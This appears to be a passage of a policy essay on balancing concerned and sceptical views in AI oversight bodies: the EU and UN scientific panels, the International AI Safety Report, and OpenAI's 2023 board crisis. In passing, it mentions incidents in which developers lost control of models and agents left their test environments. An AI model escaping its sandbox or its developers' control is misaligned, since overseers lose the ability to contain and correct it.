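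In *Fairly Balanced*, the political scientist Brown (2008) calls it a double standard that officials usually assess experts by their professional competence but representatives by their political interests. Under this practice, officials could fill a government committee on AI risk with nine excellent computer scientists who all expect humans to lose control of AI, or with nine who all find the idea absurd. They might see no imbalance in either committee because they had classed every member as an expert.

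Outsiders have rarely succeeded in challenging such choices. Five consumer organisations and a group for older people sued over a committee on microbes in food that had no consumer representatives. The trial court dismissed the case because they had offered "no specific evidence" that the committee did not adequately represent their viewpoints. They lost again on appeal in 1989, in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, where each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion. Judge Edwards dissented in part and thought a court could enforce the balance requirement. Courts have generally refused to review such claims, or have deferred heavily to the agency, on the grounds that the words "fairly balanced" give them no standard to apply.

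### The EU's panel

The European Union instead balances its scientific panel on AI by nationality and gender. Under the AI Act, the panel advises regulators on the most capable models and can alert them to serious risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires members to have up-to-date expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be impartial and objective. Each EU country, and each of the EU's partners in the European Economic Area, gets one to three members if enough suitable people apply. The European Commission must prefer the candidate of the under-represented gender when two are equally qualified.

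No rule covers board members' views on AI risk. The preamble to the regulation mentions "diverse perspectives", but only as a reason to admit some people from outside Europe. Because the rules treat diversity as a matter of nationality, a Finn and a Portuguese who studied under the same professor would count as more diverse than two researchers from Lisbon, one concerned about AI risk and the other sceptical.

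The regulation's voting rules protect minorities better. An alert about a model needs a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. A request for information from a developer needs only a third, or 20 members, including the one in charge of the task. The Commission's AI Office can turn down such a request. Any three members can ask for a public hearing. A minority can therefore try to get evidence without first persuading the majority that there is a danger.

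The European Commission names all 60 members on its website. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has spent much of his career studying existential risk at Cambridge. The members include Bengio, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, but not the well-known sceptics LeCun, Jordan, Narayanan and Kapoor. The independence rule would probably exclude LeCun anyway, if his new company counts as an AI provider.

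The panel may include sceptics who aren't famous. Most of its members are academics whose views on extinction are not widely known, and some work on subjects such as robotics, law or misinformation. Still, the list clearly includes people whose careers centre on severe risks from AI, while prominent critics of that work are hard to find on it. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models. A sceptic could usefully have argued there that the sandboxes were at fault.

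### The UN's panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a similar body with 40 members. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends members for their expertise and interdisciplinary perspective, with a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, but they don't have to disclose their views on AI.

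More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's artificial intelligence panel, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. It also quotes an American diplomat who complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote when the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

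The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists members from fields as varied as children's rights, space radiation and quantum computing. Unlike the EU, the UN admits company employees, including some from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The four sceptics missing from the EU's panel are missing from this one too. Both co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, are openly concerned. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's first report in July, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, and Ressa said that the risks to "our species" were too high.

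The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls its analysis "balanced", which it defines as judging data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. This definition concerns how the members should reason rather than who they are. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements, but the report's disclaimer describes the content as a "broad consensus" and says no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether all 40 members agreed with the executive summary's warning that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", or whether several objected.

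Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise this smoothing over. They argue that forty experts can be expected to disagree, and that the panel should make the disagreement visible. They also find it unclear why the report emphasises catastrophic risk and the most advanced models and covers the present harms of AI much more thinly. This emphasis mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members, they write. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but without knowing how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether the ranking reflects evidence or membership. Dignum sat on the earlier UN body that proposed the panel, so she is hardly an opponent of the project. Her group works on responsible AI and presumably wants more space for its own subject, which is a reason for the panel to publish its method, whoever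 is right about the emphasis.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

Sceptics do have seats on a third body, which Bengio also chairs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Kapoor among its writers and Narayanan among its senior advisers. Dietterich, who declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because of its questions, is also an adviser, as are Hinton and Stuart Russell. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations also review the text, as do companies and civil society groups.

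The writers take reviewers' comments into account "where appropriate", and the chair is ultimately responsible for the report. According to a disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual involved. A listed adviser therefore had a chance to object, but she may still disagree with the report, and the writers may not have acted on her objections.

The report handles dissent mainly by describing it. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. The UK government, which commissioned the series, similarly described an earlier edition as highlighting areas of uncertainty, consensus or dissent. Describing disagreement is more informative than reporting only a consensus, but a signed dissent would be better because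 readers could see who disagrees and what evidence might change that person's mind. Justice Jackson's dissent in the 8–1 *Chiles* decision did this, and a company's board minutes could do the same for a dissenting director.

The scope of the 2026 edition also affects which disagreements appear. Bengio and his colleagues narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. They did so partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work, which is reasonable. But a sceptic who thinks these everyday harms matter most can now dispute only how likely the frontier risks are, not whether they deserve the attention.

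### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept his seat on the board.

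Many critics blamed the directors' outlook, arguing that people who feared catastrophe had captured the board and tried to stop the company. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put money into OpenAI, attacked their "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication. Toner and McCauley did have ties to that movement, and Toner had recently co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's handling of safety unfavourably with Anthropic's.

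A later review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired, gave a different explanation. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed the former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

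OpenAI released only a summary of the review, and the board that commissioned it had already agreed to work with Altman. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times, so the loss of trust may have been partly about safety. But a director sceptical of AI risk would need accurate information just as much. The complaint was about Altman's conduct, and D'Angelo, whom few would call an effective altruist, voted the same way as Toner.

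A better balance of views might not have prevented the dismissal or its haste, but it might have changed how people received the decision. Khosla's explanation would have been much harder to believe if a well-known sceptic of catastrophic risk had been among the four directors who dismissed Altman. GAO's point that a committee must also be seen to be balanced applies here, although the employees had other reasons to want Altman back, including shares they were about to sell.

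### Ties and token seats

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements, *The New York Times* reported after Sam Altman's dismissal. Boards divided by outlook are especially prone to such deadlock, because each new member could give one side a majority.

A balanced board can deadlock over releases. Suppose two concerned and two sceptical directors split evenly on whether to release an agent. The tie delays the release if approving it takes a majority, but lets it through if stopping it takes a majority. Whoever wrote the voting rule has therefore decided the case, and the concerned and the sceptics would want different rules. A fifth director would break the tie, but the person the company chose would in effect decide every disputed release.

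The company could borrow from the EU panel and set different thresholds for different decisions. A single director might be able to demand a further test within a fixed time and budget, while a release would still need a majority. Directors would then have less reason to block a vote just to get information, although one who objected to every release could still slow the company down by requesting tests.

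A company could avoid deadlock by appointing eight directors from one side and one from the other, but the lone director might have little influence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group unanimously give an obviously wrong answer, and they agreed with the group about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they agreed with the group about a quarter as often. Directors arguing about catastrophe can't check the answer by looking, so the pressure to conform may be stronger. Two sceptics on a board of nine would probably have much more influence than one, even though the other seven could outvote them.

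An incompetent dissenter could be worse than none, because the majority would come to associate her view with bad arguments. She should have to meet the same competence standard as everyone else on the board.

### Which views get a seat?

The largest difficulty is deciding which views to represent. A company could allocate seats according to a survey, but the result would depend on which survey it chose. Under the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about five of nine seats would go to researchers who put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, while under UCL's survey, none would go to those who named existential risk as a worry.

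Two camps also don't cover the range of expert opinion. Yudkowsky and Hinton disagree about how likely disaster is, LeCun and Jordan reject the fear of extinction for different reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor would want a seat for people who care mostly about resilience. Researchers who work on discrimination might feel that none of these people represents them. A committee of five can't include all these views, and a company that tried to make room for every view could end up seating someone who denies that agents have ever left their test environments. The Pennsylvania court's test, whether a considerable number of respected professionals hold a view, would exclude that person, but someone would have to decide whose respect counts.

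Reserving board seats for particular opinions also rewards people for not changing their minds. If a company appoints a director as its sceptic and she becomes worried after reading two years of incident reports, the board is no longer balanced. She may have to give up her seat for doing what a good overseer should do. The company could avoid this by balancing the board only when it appoints people and letting their views change afterwards, but then it might end up with five directors who agree. That would be a good outcome if they had all followed the evidence, but it would resemble the groupthink at the IMF if they had merely grown used to one another.

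The company could fill the seats without judging the competing views by borrowing a method from commercial arbitration, where each party to a dispute often picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third to preside. Concerned and sceptical researchers could nominate two directors per group, and those four could choose a fifth. The company would still have to decide which researchers may nominate, whereas in arbitration the contract has already settled who the parties are.
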